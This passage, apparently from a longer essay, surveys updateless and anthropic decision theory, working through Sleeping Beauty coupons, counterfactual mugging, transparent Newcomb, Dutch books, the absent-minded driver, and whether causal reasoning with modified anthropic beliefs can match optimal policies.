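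Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, chooses the outputs for both sides together and always gets $20. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the rule as

$$EU(f)=\sum_{H} M(f,H)\,U(H),$$

where $f$ is a policy, $H$ is a possible history of the world-programs, $U(H)$ is its value, and $M(f,H)$ is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to $H$ if the agent adopts $f$. The agent finds the best $f$ before it looks at its input, and then outputs $f(X)$.

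cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, describes the same idea in terms of identity. Until something tells the agent which copy it is, it can act as if there were no fact about the matter and it were all of its copies at once.

### What Beauty should pay for a coupon

Stuart Armstrong arrived at a similar theory from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), he imagines that whenever Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. He asks for the highest price $x$ that she should pay, rather than for the probability of tails.

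Suppose first that Beauty cares only about some cause outside herself and gives it everything she wins. Before she goes to sleep, she can see that she will buy once after heads and twice after tails. The expected gain is

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x,$$

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. The price is the same if she wants to maximise the total wellbeing of her waking selves. If she cares about their average wellbeing, the two purchases after tails no longer count double. The expected gain is then $\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x$, and she should stop at £1/2. These two prices match the probabilities of tails that supporters of SIA and SSA defend.

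The most a selfish Beauty will pay is either £2/3 or £1/2, depending on what she counts as herself. In a variant without an original Beauty, a machine creates one person after heads and two after tails. The possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. The chances are 1/4 that only Sleeping Beauty exists, 1/4 that only Snow White exists, and 1/2 that both do. If Sleeping Beauty identifies with one particular body, she doesn't care what happens when only Snow White exists. Her expected gain at price $x$ is then $\tfrac14(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)$, which is positive below £2/3. If she identifies with anyone who has her mind, she cares about whoever exists after heads, and her limit is £1/2.

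| What Beauty cares about | Highest price for the coupon |
|---|---|
| A cause outside herself | £2/3 |
| The total wellbeing of her copies | £2/3 |
| The average wellbeing of her copies | £1/2 |
| Herself, as a particular body | £2/3 |
| Herself, as a particular mind | £1/2 |

So a selfish agent and an altruistic one can face the same coin and coupon, agree on every fact about the set-up, and rightly act differently. The robot's best policy also depends on its goal. Its goal is the total result of all the runs, so "move" is the better policy while $c$ is below 3. If its goal were the average result per run, "move" would be worth $\tfrac12\cdot3+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{3-2c}{3}=2-\tfrac{c}{3}$, and the limit on $c$ would rise to 6.

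For the unselfish agents, Armstrong needs little more than the principle that an agent can commit itself to a later decision if its later self remembers the commitment and shares its preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences, since each wants the money for itself. For them, Armstrong adds the principle that agents should decide alike in any two problems with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs. He admits that a causal decision theorist, who judges an act by what it causes, could object, because Beauty's choice on Monday does not cause her choice on Tuesday. The results for selfish agents are therefore less secure than those for unselfish ones.

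In Armstrong's theory, SSA's trouble with reference classes turns into a question about whom the agent cares about. Suppose Beauty wants the highest average wellbeing in a population that also contains $n$ other people. Setting her expected gain to zero gives a highest price of

$$x=\frac{2(1+n)}{4+3n},$$

which is £1/2 if there is nobody else, about 65 pence if there are ten others, and close to £2/3 if there are very many. It is much less strange for a decision to depend on whose welfare the agent is averaging than for the probability of a coin toss to depend on whether chimpanzees are in the class.

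Identical copies can rely on making the same choice. Armstrong extends the theory to agents who differ by defining a linking, which is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if believing it would lead both agents to decisions that make it true. For two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not, because both players would respond to it in the same way. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. If the two agents would gain unequal amounts, they also need a way to divide the gains, which Armstrong does not specify.

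The theory still works in some infinite universes where SIA and SSA break down, for example if utilities have upper and lower limits. Armstrong also applies it to the presumptuous philosopher. If she adds up the winnings of all her copies, she should accept very long odds on the larger universe, even if she isn't confident that the universe is large, because many more copies would collect there. Armstrong also finds no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

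Dai later questioned whether this is a solution. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he lists as an open problem that UDT turns rival theories of self-location into rival preferences, and asks where those preferences come from. Beauty, for example, may have no settled view about whether to add or average her waking selves' winnings. Dai also notes that UDT's utility function has no place for a goal such as "good things for me, whichever copy I am", although people seem to have goals like that. Vanessa Kosoy replied that it always makes sense to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so someone who doesn't is irrational, like someone whose plans for next week change when next week arrives. This argument works for a person who expects to be copied, but it is less convincing for a copy who wakes up afterwards, wants the money and never made such a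 commitment.

### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, devised a puzzle that shows what the policy view can cost. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and predicts people accurately, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so it asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

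$$\tfrac12(-\$100)+\tfrac12(\$10{,}000)=\$4{,}950,$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs you $100.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. Omega will never come back, and you had no chance to commit yourself before the toss. The coin is also deterministic, so you cannot assume that half of all parallel universes contain a version of you who has the money.

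UDT recommends paying. Dai writes the puzzle as a short program that calls $S$ if the coin lands on the losing side and a routine that predicts $S$ if it lands on the winning side. Paying is best if it makes a favourable prediction more likely by more than one percentage point, because a 1% chance of $10,000 is worth $100.

Under the two best-known decision theories, whether an agent agrees to pay depends on when it is asked. According to LessWrong, a causal decision theorist would agree if asked before Omega examines her, since her agreement would cause Omega to predict payment. If asked after the examination, she would refuse, even if the coin were still covered. Evidential decision theory judges an act by what an agent should expect on learning that it does the act. Its followers would agree at any time until they saw the coin, and then refuse. An agent that can foresee this change of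 mind has a reason to commit itself in advance, while a UDT agent doesn't need to.

The puzzle is partly about location, because if Omega predicts your choice by simulating you, a simulated copy hears the same request in the world where the coin landed heads. You might be that copy, in which case agreeing costs you nothing and earns the real you $10,000. LessWrong's entry notes that causal and evidential decision theorists who reason this way can also end up paying. If Omega instead bases its prediction on a long interview with your friends, no copy hears the request after heads, so an agent that locates itself knows that the coin landed tails and keeps the money. A UDT agent still pays, provided it believes that Omega's prediction depends on its policy.

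The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which comes from Gary Drescher, shows the benefit of choosing a policy more clearly. There are two transparent boxes, and the small one contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the large box if it expected you to leave the small one behind on seeing the large one full. Otherwise, the large box is empty. You see the $1 million, and you can take only the large box or take both and get an extra $1,000. Agents who would take both will rarely see the large box full, so the best policy is to leave the small box.

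The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critique of a close relative of UDT. He argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000. He accepts that most people who choose rationally will leave with $1,000, while most who choose irrationally will leave with a million. Those who get the million receive it in the world they live in, whereas an agent who pays in counterfactual mugging knows that the $10,000 belongs to a world that never happened.

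### When an agent may trust what it sees

An agent that chooses a policy can still rely on some of what it sees. Someone who sees rain through the window can take an umbrella without considering what would have been best on a dry day. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives a definition that separates cases like this from the two puzzles.

A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds together with a list of questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. For example, eight worlds could be factored into three yes-or-no questions: whether it is raining, whether the agent would take an umbrella on seeing rain, and whether it would take one on seeing a dry street. The history of any further question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. The history of whether the agent gets wet contains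 the first two factors, the weather and what the agent does when it sees rain. Two questions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. Conditional orthogonality is defined similarly but considers only the worlds where some event holds. Garrabrant proves that two questions are conditionally orthogonal exactly when they are conditionally independent in every probability distribution in which the factors are independent.

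Let $A$ be the agent's choice, $E$ an event, $X_E$ the question whether $E$ holds, and $W$ a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. The agent observes $E$ if

$$A\perp X_E\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\perp W\mid \text{not-}E.$$

An agent can safely assume that an event $E$ holds if its choice can't affect whether $E$ holds, and if its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about when $E$ doesn't hold. At worst, the agent will be wrong in worlds where its choice doesn't matter.

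The agent's response to rain satisfies both conditions, because it can't change the weather and is never used on a dry day. An agent that responds differently to rain and dry weather counts as observing the weather if it divides into two subagents, one that observes the rain and one that observes the dry street.

In transparent Newcomb, what the agent would do on seeing a full box helps determine whether the box is full. The first condition fails, so by Garrabrant's definition the agent does not observe the contents of the box, even though it sees them. In counterfactual mugging, the agent can't affect the coin, so the first condition holds. The second fails because whether the agent would pay after tails determines whether it gets $10,000 after heads.

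| Event the agent seems to see | Can its choice affect the event? | Does its choice matter if the event fails? | Does it observe the event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining | No | No | Yes |
| The large box is full | Yes | No, if the predictor never errs | No |
| Omega's coin landed tails | No | Yes | No |

The definition also covers a robot that tries to locate itself by what it sees. Suppose a screen in the warehouse shows how the coin landed, and the robot's camera image includes a screen that reads "heads". If the simulator that runs after tails shows its copies a false "heads" screen, the robot's response to this image loses it $c$ in each simulated run. The second condition then fails, and the robot cannot safely assume that the coin landed heads. If the simulator shows its copies a "tails" screen instead, the response to "heads" has no effect after tails, so the robot can safely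 assume that the coin landed heads. The only run after heads is in the warehouse, so the robot can also treat itself as being there, and it should output "move" whatever $c$ is.

Hardly any observation would strictly pass this test if someone might be predicting the agent. Garrabrant suggests that an agent can also use orthogonality as a simplifying assumption. On seeing heads, it might assume that its decision has no effect in the worlds where the coin landed tails. This may be only approximately true, but an agent smaller than its world has to work with approximations.

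### The prior and the world-program

An updateless agent evaluates policies using its prior probabilities, which it never revises. A bad prior therefore harms it more than it would harm an ordinary Bayesian, whose prior matters less as evidence comes in.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's sum comes from. Omega tells the agent about the game only after the coin has landed, so he has to evaluate it from a standpoint he never occupied, in which he knew about the game and gave each side an even chance. If he may pick the standpoint, he could pick one that includes the fact that the coin landed tails, and then refusing is the best policy. The choice is even harder if Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, because one must then decide how much arithmetic the prior should include. LessWrong's entry describes the theory of uncertainty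 about mathematics as unfinished.

A commenter on Nesov's puzzle invented another being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent meets No-mega with probability $p$ and plays Omega's game with probability $1-p$, a policy of paying is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ dollars and a policy of refusing is worth $10{,}000p$ dollars. Paying is better only if $p$ is below about 33%. Other readers answered that the agent can ignore No-mega once Omega has appeared, but that answer seems to involve some updating. An updateless agent can ignore No-mega only if the prior already made it much less likely than Omega, which is reasonable but still a judgement about the prior.

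Dai wrote in 2023 that he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior were arbitrary. Kosoy replied that the prior is subjective, as in Solomonoff induction, and that agents with a given prior will tend to flourish in the kinds of universe it favours, with no prior best in all universes. She may well be right, but an updateless agent can't rely on evidence to reduce the prior's influence in quite the way that Solomonoff induction does. It can reproduce ordinary learning, as in the urn example, but evidence doesn't change the weights that the prior gives it for trading off one world against another.

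The agent also needs to know which systems in the world receive its inputs and carry out its outputs. In Dai's examples, the world-program specifies this by calling $S$ by name. The laws of physics contain no such call, so the robot needs an observer rule to identify which voltages in the warehouse are the input $X$, and a matching rule to identify which movement of the motor is the output "move". Dai suggested treating the universe as a mathematical object in which $S$ is embedded, and listed how to translate goals about the physical world into goals about world-programs as a major open problem. He added in 2023 that people have no access to their own source code, so it is unclear how they could look for it in the world.

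Mistakes here can lead the robot to choose an action with negative value. Suppose that $c$ is 5 and the simulator runs a compressed version of the robot's program, which the robot doesn't recognise. The robot finds only the call in the warehouse, so it values "move" at 3 and chooses it, although the true value is $3-5=-2$.

The policy view therefore needs an observer rule, though a less demanding one than the second view needs. The rule has to find every system that depends on the agent's output, but it doesn't have to pick one of them as the agent or weigh two runs in the same world against each other. The ten bits that favoured the simulator under UDASSA make no difference here, because both runs contribute to the result whatever the lengths of their addresses.

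The robot can also treat uncertainty about the rule as ordinary uncertainty about consequences. Suppose it assigns a 50% chance to the compressed program always giving the same output as its own, and a 50% chance to the two being unconnected. The expected loss from "move" in the simulator then halves, so the advantage of "move" over "check" is $3-\tfrac{c}{2}$. The robot still never considers whether it is the one in the simulator. However, it lacks a way to search a physical description for the systems that depend on its output, which is the problem that infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to solve.

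### Judging acts and judging policies

Schwarz and Dai may be answering different questions. One question is which policy would be best to have, and the other is which act is best now for an agent who already has a policy and is looking at a full box. In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Cole Wyeth argues that these questions belong to different theories. Action theory separates the decision maker from the rest of the universe and is about what it would be best to do. Policy theory is about which way of deciding is best if parts of the environment can read or predict it. Agent theory is about what it would be best to build, given that the agent runs on hardware and has limited computing power. Wyeth thinks that many disputes between decision theories come from comparing answers to different questions.

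On this reading, it is consistent to say that a designer should build a robot that pays Omega and that a robot already being asked for $100 would do better to keep it. UDT's supporters find this position unstable, because a robot that can rewrite its own program will want to make itself into one that pays before it meets Omega. A commenter on DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that agents that update on where they are would often choose to become updateless, so most agents would eventually be updateless or descend from agents that made the change. The commenter finds it odd that updating could be correct if almost nobody would be doing it.

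DiGiovanni defends combining evidential decision theory with SIA or a version of SSA. It would be strange if what Beauty should believe about a coin depended on how she regards the choices of her other selves. The comment shows at most that agents have reason to stop acting on such beliefs, not that the beliefs are false.

The question about policies seems more important than the question about acts for an agent that someone is about to build, or that can rebuild itself. But it can't fully replace the question about acts, because an agent may have to act before it has a chance to choose its policy, and then its location can matter again. Wyeth, for example, would take only one box in Newcomb's problem because he thinks there is about an even chance that he is in the predictor's simulation. He would take both if he knew that he wasn't.

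## Whether the views recommend different acts

Wyeth's reason for taking one box is a belief about where he might be, but taking one box is also the best policy. If beliefs about location always led to the best policy, the dispute about them would not affect what an agent does. In the warehouse example, only some of them do. The result also depends on what the robot should attribute to its own choice.

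### Four sums for one robot

Under causal decision theory, the robot treats the outputs of the other runs as fixed. Under evidential decision theory, it also counts the results of those runs, because its own output is evidence of theirs.

If the robot follows SIA, it gives probability 1/2 to being in the warehouse and 1/2 to being in the simulator. A causal reasoner with these beliefs values "move" at

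$$\tfrac12\cdot 3-\tfrac12\cdot c=\tfrac{3-c}{2}.$$

If it follows SSA, it gives heads and tails 1/2 each. An evidential reasoner then adds up the results of all the runs on each side of the coin:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 3+\tfrac12\,(3-2c)=3-c.$$

Both robots move when $c$ is below 3, exactly as the best policy requires. Swapping the beliefs gives different limits.

| Beliefs | Reasoning | Value of "move" | Moves if *c* is below |
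|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | Best policy | 3 − *c* | 3 |
| SIA | Causal | ½·3 − ½·*c* = (3 − *c*)/2 | 3 |
| SSA | Evidential | ½·3 + ½·(3 − 2*c*) = 3 − *c* | 3 |
| SSA | Causal | ⅔·3 − ⅓·*c* = 2 − *c*/3 | 6 |
| SIA | Evidential | ¼·3 + ¾·(3 − 2*c*) = 3 − 3*c*/2 | 2 |

The gain of 3 happens once whichever way the coin lands. The loss of $c$ happens twice half of the time, which is once on average, so gain and loss should carry equal weight. The causal robot with SSA weights the gain by 2/3 and the loss by 1/3, so it under-counts the simulated runs. This happens because SSA splits the probability of tails among three runs, and causal reasoning then counts only each run's own result. At $c=4$ this robot moves and loses 1 on average. It behaves as Armstrong's averaging agent would, although its goal is to maximize the total.

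The evidential robot with SIA makes the opposite mistake. It counts the extra runs after tails twice, first when it raises the probability of tails to 3/4 and again when it adds up all their losses. This gives the loss one and a half times the weight of the gain. At $c=2.5$ the robot refuses to move, although moving is worth 0.5.

The pattern does not depend on the numbers. Let $p(w)$ be the prior probability of a world, $n(w)$ the number of runs in it that receive the image, and $G(w)$ the total gain there if they all move. The policy is worth $\sum_w p(w)\,G(w)$. Under SIA each run in $w$ has probability $p(w)/N$, where $N$ is the expected number of runs, so a causal reasoner's value is the policy's value divided by $N$. In the warehouse $N$ is 2, and dividing by it never changes which act is better. Under SSA each run has probability $p(w)/n(w)$ instead, and this does change the comparison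 between worlds. (All of this assumes that each run's result adds to the total whatever the other runs do.)

UDASSA makes a larger difference. Suppose the heads and tails worlds have equally long descriptions, the warehouse run has an 80-bit address in each, and both simulated runs have 70-bit addresses. The weights of the four runs are then 1, 1, 1,024 and 1,024. A causal reasoner with these beliefs moves only if $2\cdot 3$ exceeds $2{,}048\,c$, which requires $c$ to be below about 0.003. An evidential reasoner with the same beliefs moves only if $c$ is below about 1.5. Neither combination of UDASSA and a decision theory matches the best policy, and a different description language would change both limits. An agent that takes itself to be its program, and whose goal refers to the accounts for the whole set-up, does the same calculation as the policy chooser.

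### Bets that exploit the mismatch

Whether Beauty should take a bet also depends on how she pairs a view of probability with a decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* gives the example of a bet, offered at each waking, that wins $60 if the coin landed heads and loses $40 if it landed tails. Under SSA, Beauty gives each side probability 1/2. If she reasons causally, the bet is worth $\tfrac12\cdot60-\tfrac12\cdot40=\$10$ and she takes it. If she reasons evidentially, she expects that if she takes it now, she takes it at both wakings after tails, so it is worth $\tfrac12\cdot60-\tfrac12\cdot80=-\$10$ and she refuses.

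The post argues that she should still reason causally, because the −$10 figure measures only how welcome the news of her betting would be. But a Beauty who takes the bet every week will lose $10 a week on average. A supporter of causal reasoning can avoid this loss by changing Beauty's beliefs instead of her decision theory. Under SIA, tails has probability 2/3, so the causal value of the bet is $\tfrac13\cdot60-\tfrac23\cdot40$, or about −$6.67.

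A bookmaker can make the loss certain by adding a bet on Sunday, when everyone agrees that heads has probability 1/2. A set of bets that are each acceptable on their own but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book.

| Bet | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Against SSA with causal reasoning** | | |
| Sunday | −£30 | +£32 |
| At each waking | +£22 | −£20 |
| Total | −£8 | −£8 |
| **Against SIA with evidential reasoning** | | |
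| Sunday | +£30 | −£28 |
| At each waking | −£38 | +£10 |
| Total | −£8 | −£8 |

The bookmaker has to make the waking offer on Tuesday as well as Monday, and Beauty has to know this. If the offer came only on Mondays, she would learn from it what day it was and change her mind about the coin.

Conversely, no bets of this kind can guarantee a loss for a causal reasoner who follows SIA, or for an evidential reasoner whose probability for the coin changes only when she learns something about the world itself. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at wakings she cannot tell apart, that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin, and that the bet has no side effects.

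Lewis's own version of the 1/2 answer does not meet the condition on evidential reasoners. On learning that it is Monday, his Beauty raises her credence in heads to 2/3. If she took a bet on Sunday that loses £15 on heads and wins £16 on tails, she will then accept another that wins £10 on heads and loses £19 on tails. Together, the bets lose her £5 on heads and £3 on tails. Evidential reasoning does not prevent this loss, because she has only one choice left to make after the announcement. A Beauty who stays at 1/2 when she hears that it is Monday refuses the second bet.

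Some philosophers hoped to decide between the answers by accuracy instead of money. Let $x$ be Beauty's probability for heads, and let her penalty at each waking be the square of $x$'s distance from the truth. Adding the penalties across her wakings gives an expected penalty of $\tfrac12(1-x)^2+\tfrac12\cdot2x^2$, which is lowest at $x=\tfrac13$. Averaging them within each world gives $\tfrac12(1-x)^2+\tfrac12x^2$, which is lowest at $x=\tfrac12$. The choice between adding and averaging depends on the same dispute about decision theory. Causal reasoners have reason to add, since an error at one waking does not cause an error at another, while evidential reasoners have reason to average, since each error is a sign of the other.

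The two successful pairings are not equally robust. Suppose someone paints a coloured frame around each camera image. After heads, the single run gets red, green or blue at random. After tails, the three runs get one colour each, in random order. If the robot sees red, some run was certain to see that colour after tails, but the chance was only a third after heads. SIA therefore assigns heads probability 1/4, and so does SSA if its reference class contains only runs with exactly this image. An evidential robot will presumably take its own output as a sign of what the runs with green and blue frames do. It then values "move" at $\tfrac14\cdot3+\tfrac34(3-2c)$, so the seemingly irrelevant frame lowers its limit from 3 to 2. The causal robot with SIA still gets $(3-c)/2$.

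Widening the class to all runs fixes this case, since the probability of heads returns to 1/2. But it causes an error in the earlier case, where six further runs with a different image follow tails. The probability of heads is then 3/4, so the evidential robot values "move" at $3-\tfrac{c}{2}$ and accepts any $c$ below 6. SSA with evidential reasoning is reliable if the class contains exactly those runs whose outputs are correlated with this run's output. It is strange for a probability to depend on that, which is a reason to favour combining SIA with causal reasoning.

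### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver is the best-known case in which an agent's own act affects how likely it is to be in each place. He sits in a bar planning his way home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has passed another.

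If the driver can't randomise, he should plan to continue, since always leaving the highway is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks there is an even chance that it is the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2. Yet if he is the kind of driver who leaves, he must be at the first exit, where he should continue, so his reasoning is circular.

If he can randomise and continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the plan is worth

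$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p=\tfrac23$, where it equals 4/3. With this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so the SIA probability of being at the first is $1/(1+\tfrac23)=\tfrac35$. Suppose that he now plans anew. If $a$ is his probability of being at the first exit, continuing with probability $p$ from here on is worth

$$a\,(4p-3p^2)+(1-a)(4-3p),$$

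which is highest at $p=(7a-3)/6a$. For $a=\tfrac35$ this gives $p=\tfrac13$. He now wants to leave twice as often as he planned.

In the bar, he would have valued this new plan at only 1. The plan is also inconsistent with the belief used to derive it. A driver who continues only a third of the time reaches the second exit less often, so $a$, his probability of being at the first exit, should be 3/4, which makes the best $p$ 1/2. Only $p=\tfrac49$ is optimal given the value of $a$ it implies. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the one time-consistent strategy, though it is worth about 1.19, less than the plan he started with.

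The replanning formula repeats the double-counting from the warehouse. Its probabilities already count the second exit as an additional occasion for choice, and it also lets one value of $p$ govern both exits. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, maintain that the considerations at the planning stage and the action stage differ but that there is no paradox. The driver at an exit decides what to do there and nowhere else, so he should treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he continues two times in three at the other exit, the two acts are worth

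$$\text{leave: }\tfrac35\cdot0+\tfrac25\cdot4=\tfrac85,\qquad \text{continue: }\tfrac35\left(\tfrac13\cdot4+\tfrac23\cdot1\right)+\tfrac25\cdot1=\tfrac85.$$

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. A companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, states that the optimal decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

Piccione and Rubinstein had proved in their original article that this method always permits the best plan. They also described an alternative set of beliefs, which amounts to SSA. The probability of each complete journey is divided equally among the exits the driver reaches, so the first exit has probability $1-\tfrac p2$. With these beliefs, an evidential driver values each plan just as he did in the bar, and chooses $p=\tfrac23$. A causal driver at $p=\tfrac23$ would value continuing at 5/3 and leaving at 4/3, so he would want to continue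 more often. The four pairings give the following results.

| Beliefs | Reasoning | Probability of continuing | Worth in the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Causal | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| SSA | Evidential | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| SSA | Causal | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
| SIA | Evidential | about 0.53 | 1.28 |

The last line is for a driver who lets his beliefs about location change with each value of $p$ he considers, which gives $\sqrt{7/3}-1$.

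In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply to this and several other proposed solutions without accepting any as the only correct one. They ask why a driver should believe that a change of mind now is a one-off event rather than evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They also object to treating him as two independent agents, because that game has an equilibrium in which one agent leaves and the other continues, with a payoff of 2 that no single driver could achieve.

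They also devised a test in which the driver runs a program at each exit to compute the rational strategy. The program then lets him type "Y" to carry out that strategy or "N" to replace the program for good with one that continues with a different probability. A rational driver should apparently always type "Y". But if the replacement continues a third of the time, and he believes that he has always typed "Y" before, he expects a payoff of 1.8 from typing "N" and only 1.6 from typing "Y".

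This test is less damaging than it looks, because the "N" key is a new resource. Typing it at the first exit also changes what happens at the second. If the driver plans to type "N" with probability $q$ whenever the program asks, the plan is worth

$$q+(1-q)\cdot\tfrac23\,(2+q)=\tfrac43+\tfrac q3-\tfrac{2q^2}{3},$$

which is highest at $q=\tfrac14$, where it equals 1.375. The driver in the bar would therefore also want to use the key sometimes, and his two standpoints still agree. The question about evidence remains, though, since nothing in the sums shows that he ought to treat his other choice as fixed.

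### Newcomb's problem as a question about location

In the original Newcomb problem, unlike the transparent version, you can see the $1,000 in one box but not whether the other, opaque box holds $1 million. Evidential reasoners take only the opaque box, while causal reasoners take both because nothing they do now can change what is in it.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from a suggestion that several others had made. The predictor might work by simulating you, and then you might be the simulation. If you are, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If you give each possibility 1/2, taking one box has a causal advantage of

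$$\tfrac12\cdot\$1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot\$1{,}000=\$499{,}500.$$

Any probability above 1 in 1,001 of being the simulation is enough to justify taking only one box. The argument assumes that the simulated you wants the real you to have the money. If each wants money only for itself, the simulation has nothing to gain and the real you should take both boxes.

The choice of probabilities matters again if the predictor is less reliable. Suppose it tosses a coin, simulates you after tails, and after heads decides at random whether to fill the opaque box, so that it is right 75% of the time. The chance of being the simulation is 1/3 under SIA and 1/4 under SSA. With $1,000 in the transparent box, a causal reasoner takes one box on either view. With $400,000 in it, taking one box is still the best policy, with an average of $750,000 against $650,000 for taking both. A causal reasoner with SIA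 takes one box, but one with SSA takes both, because $\tfrac14\cdot\$1{,}000{,}000$ is less than $\tfrac34\cdot\$400{,}000$.

### Can causal reasoning always match the best policy?

Cooper and colleagues ask whether some set of beliefs about its location would let a causal reasoner reach the best policy whenever parts of the world depend on how the agent decides. They describe each such part by a dependence function $F$. For example, if the agent cooperates with probability $p$, that part cooperates with probability $F(p)$, where $F(p)=p$ if the part is a perfect copy of the agent.

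Their main example is a pair of twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and must each either stay silent or testify. Theodora takes a drug and makes her decision twice without remembering. She counts as cooperating only if she stays silent both times. If she does, Dorothea gets 3 for staying silent and 5 for testifying. Otherwise Dorothea gets 0 or 2. The twins reason alike, but Theodora is the more indecisive, with

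$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3.$$

This is what one would get if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, took a majority vote, and followed the majority with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore think of herself as equally likely to be any of seven people, six of whom are simulations. A causal reasoner with these beliefs can settle on staying silent with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy.

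This construction works whenever $F$ is a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues extend it in two ways. If $F$ is continuous, one can approximate it as closely as one likes by adding simulations, and some sequence of policies that a causal reasoner could adopt then approaches the best one. If $F$ is also differentiable, the simulations need to be accurate only for small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow, because a causal reasoner considers only whether to depart from that policy.

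Their most general method, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding, has no simulations at all. It weights each place $s$ by how sensitive that part of the world is to the agent's policy:

$$P(s)=\frac{\rho_{i(s)}\;E[\#(s)]}{\sum_{s'}\rho_{i(s')}\;E[\#(s')]}.$$

Here $E[\#(s)]$ is the expected number of times that $s$ occurs, $i(s)$ is the part of the world that acts there, and $\rho$ is its weight. If exact copies have a weight of 1, this is SIA. Cooper and colleagues prove that if $F$ is differentiable everywhere, a causal reasoner with these beliefs can adopt a policy $\pi$ if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's expected value, and that the best policy always meets this condition.

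Causal reasoning also allows inferior policies. Dorothea can settle on 0.88, but also on always testifying or on staying silent with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all. The reason is clearer in a simpler case, where two runs of a program earn 4 if both output A, 1 if both output B and nothing if they differ. A causal reasoner who expects the other run to output B should output B too, while an evidential reasoner and a policy chooser both see that A is better. So the theorem shows that causal reasoning allows the best policy, but something else has to select it.

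It is also unclear whether these probabilities are beliefs, because the weights $\rho$ are not unique. In a variant with medicated twins, one construction gives Dorothea a probability of 1/3 of being herself and another gives 1/6, and both let her settle on staying silent. Cooper and colleagues say they are looking for beliefs that justify good policies, but someone who wants to know where she is would expect evidence to favour one of the two figures.

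The method has limits. For example, a predictor might fill the box only for agents whose probability of taking one box is exactly 1/2. The slightest change of policy would then empty the box, so $F$ jumps, and no number of simulated choices could reproduce the jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that some problems with such jumps have only one best policy, and that no acceptable theory of location can justify it. They count a theory as acceptable if the agent gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, believes that its choice there makes a difference, and gives no probability to places that cannot occur. Their proof also assumes that each part of the world randomises afresh whenever it acts, and they show that the result needs this assumption.

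### What a fair test of a decision theory requires

Some supporters of updateless decision theory argue that many of these comparisons are unfair because the agent in the puzzle has false beliefs about the puzzle. They treat a decision problem as a process that can be run with different ways of deciding, which lets them check whether the agent's beliefs would be correct if it decided in a given way.

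Observation calibration requires that, after any observation that can occur, the agent's probabilities match the true probabilities given that observation, in the worlds that result from its way of deciding. This rules out a standard example against evidential reasoning, at least as a test of causal reasoners, in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer and smoking itself is harmless. A causal reasoner smokes, but if everyone reasons causally, people smoke with or without the gene, so smoking is no longer a sign of cancer. An agent that still believes it is a sign is mistaken. Transparent Newcomb meets the requirement because the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty according to whatever way of deciding the agent uses.

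Subjective-state calibration is stricter about predictors. It requires the agent's beliefs in any given state to be accurate over all the occasions on which the agent is in that state, taken together, including those that occur only in a simulation. This rules out the usual version of transparent Newcomb, in which the predictor simulates an agent that is certain it sees a full box when there is none. The predictor may only simulate an agent that believes that it seems to see a full box and that it might be in a simulation. Such an agent can use the simulation argument to choose correctly without ignoring its evidence.

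Applying subjective-state calibration also requires deciding how to count repeated occasions. In the warehouse, the true probability of heads is 1/4 if each run counts once and 1/2 if each world counts once, so subjective-state calibration cannot settle the dispute between SIA and SSA. Observation calibration avoids the issue because it depends only on whether the image arrives, which it does after both heads and tails.

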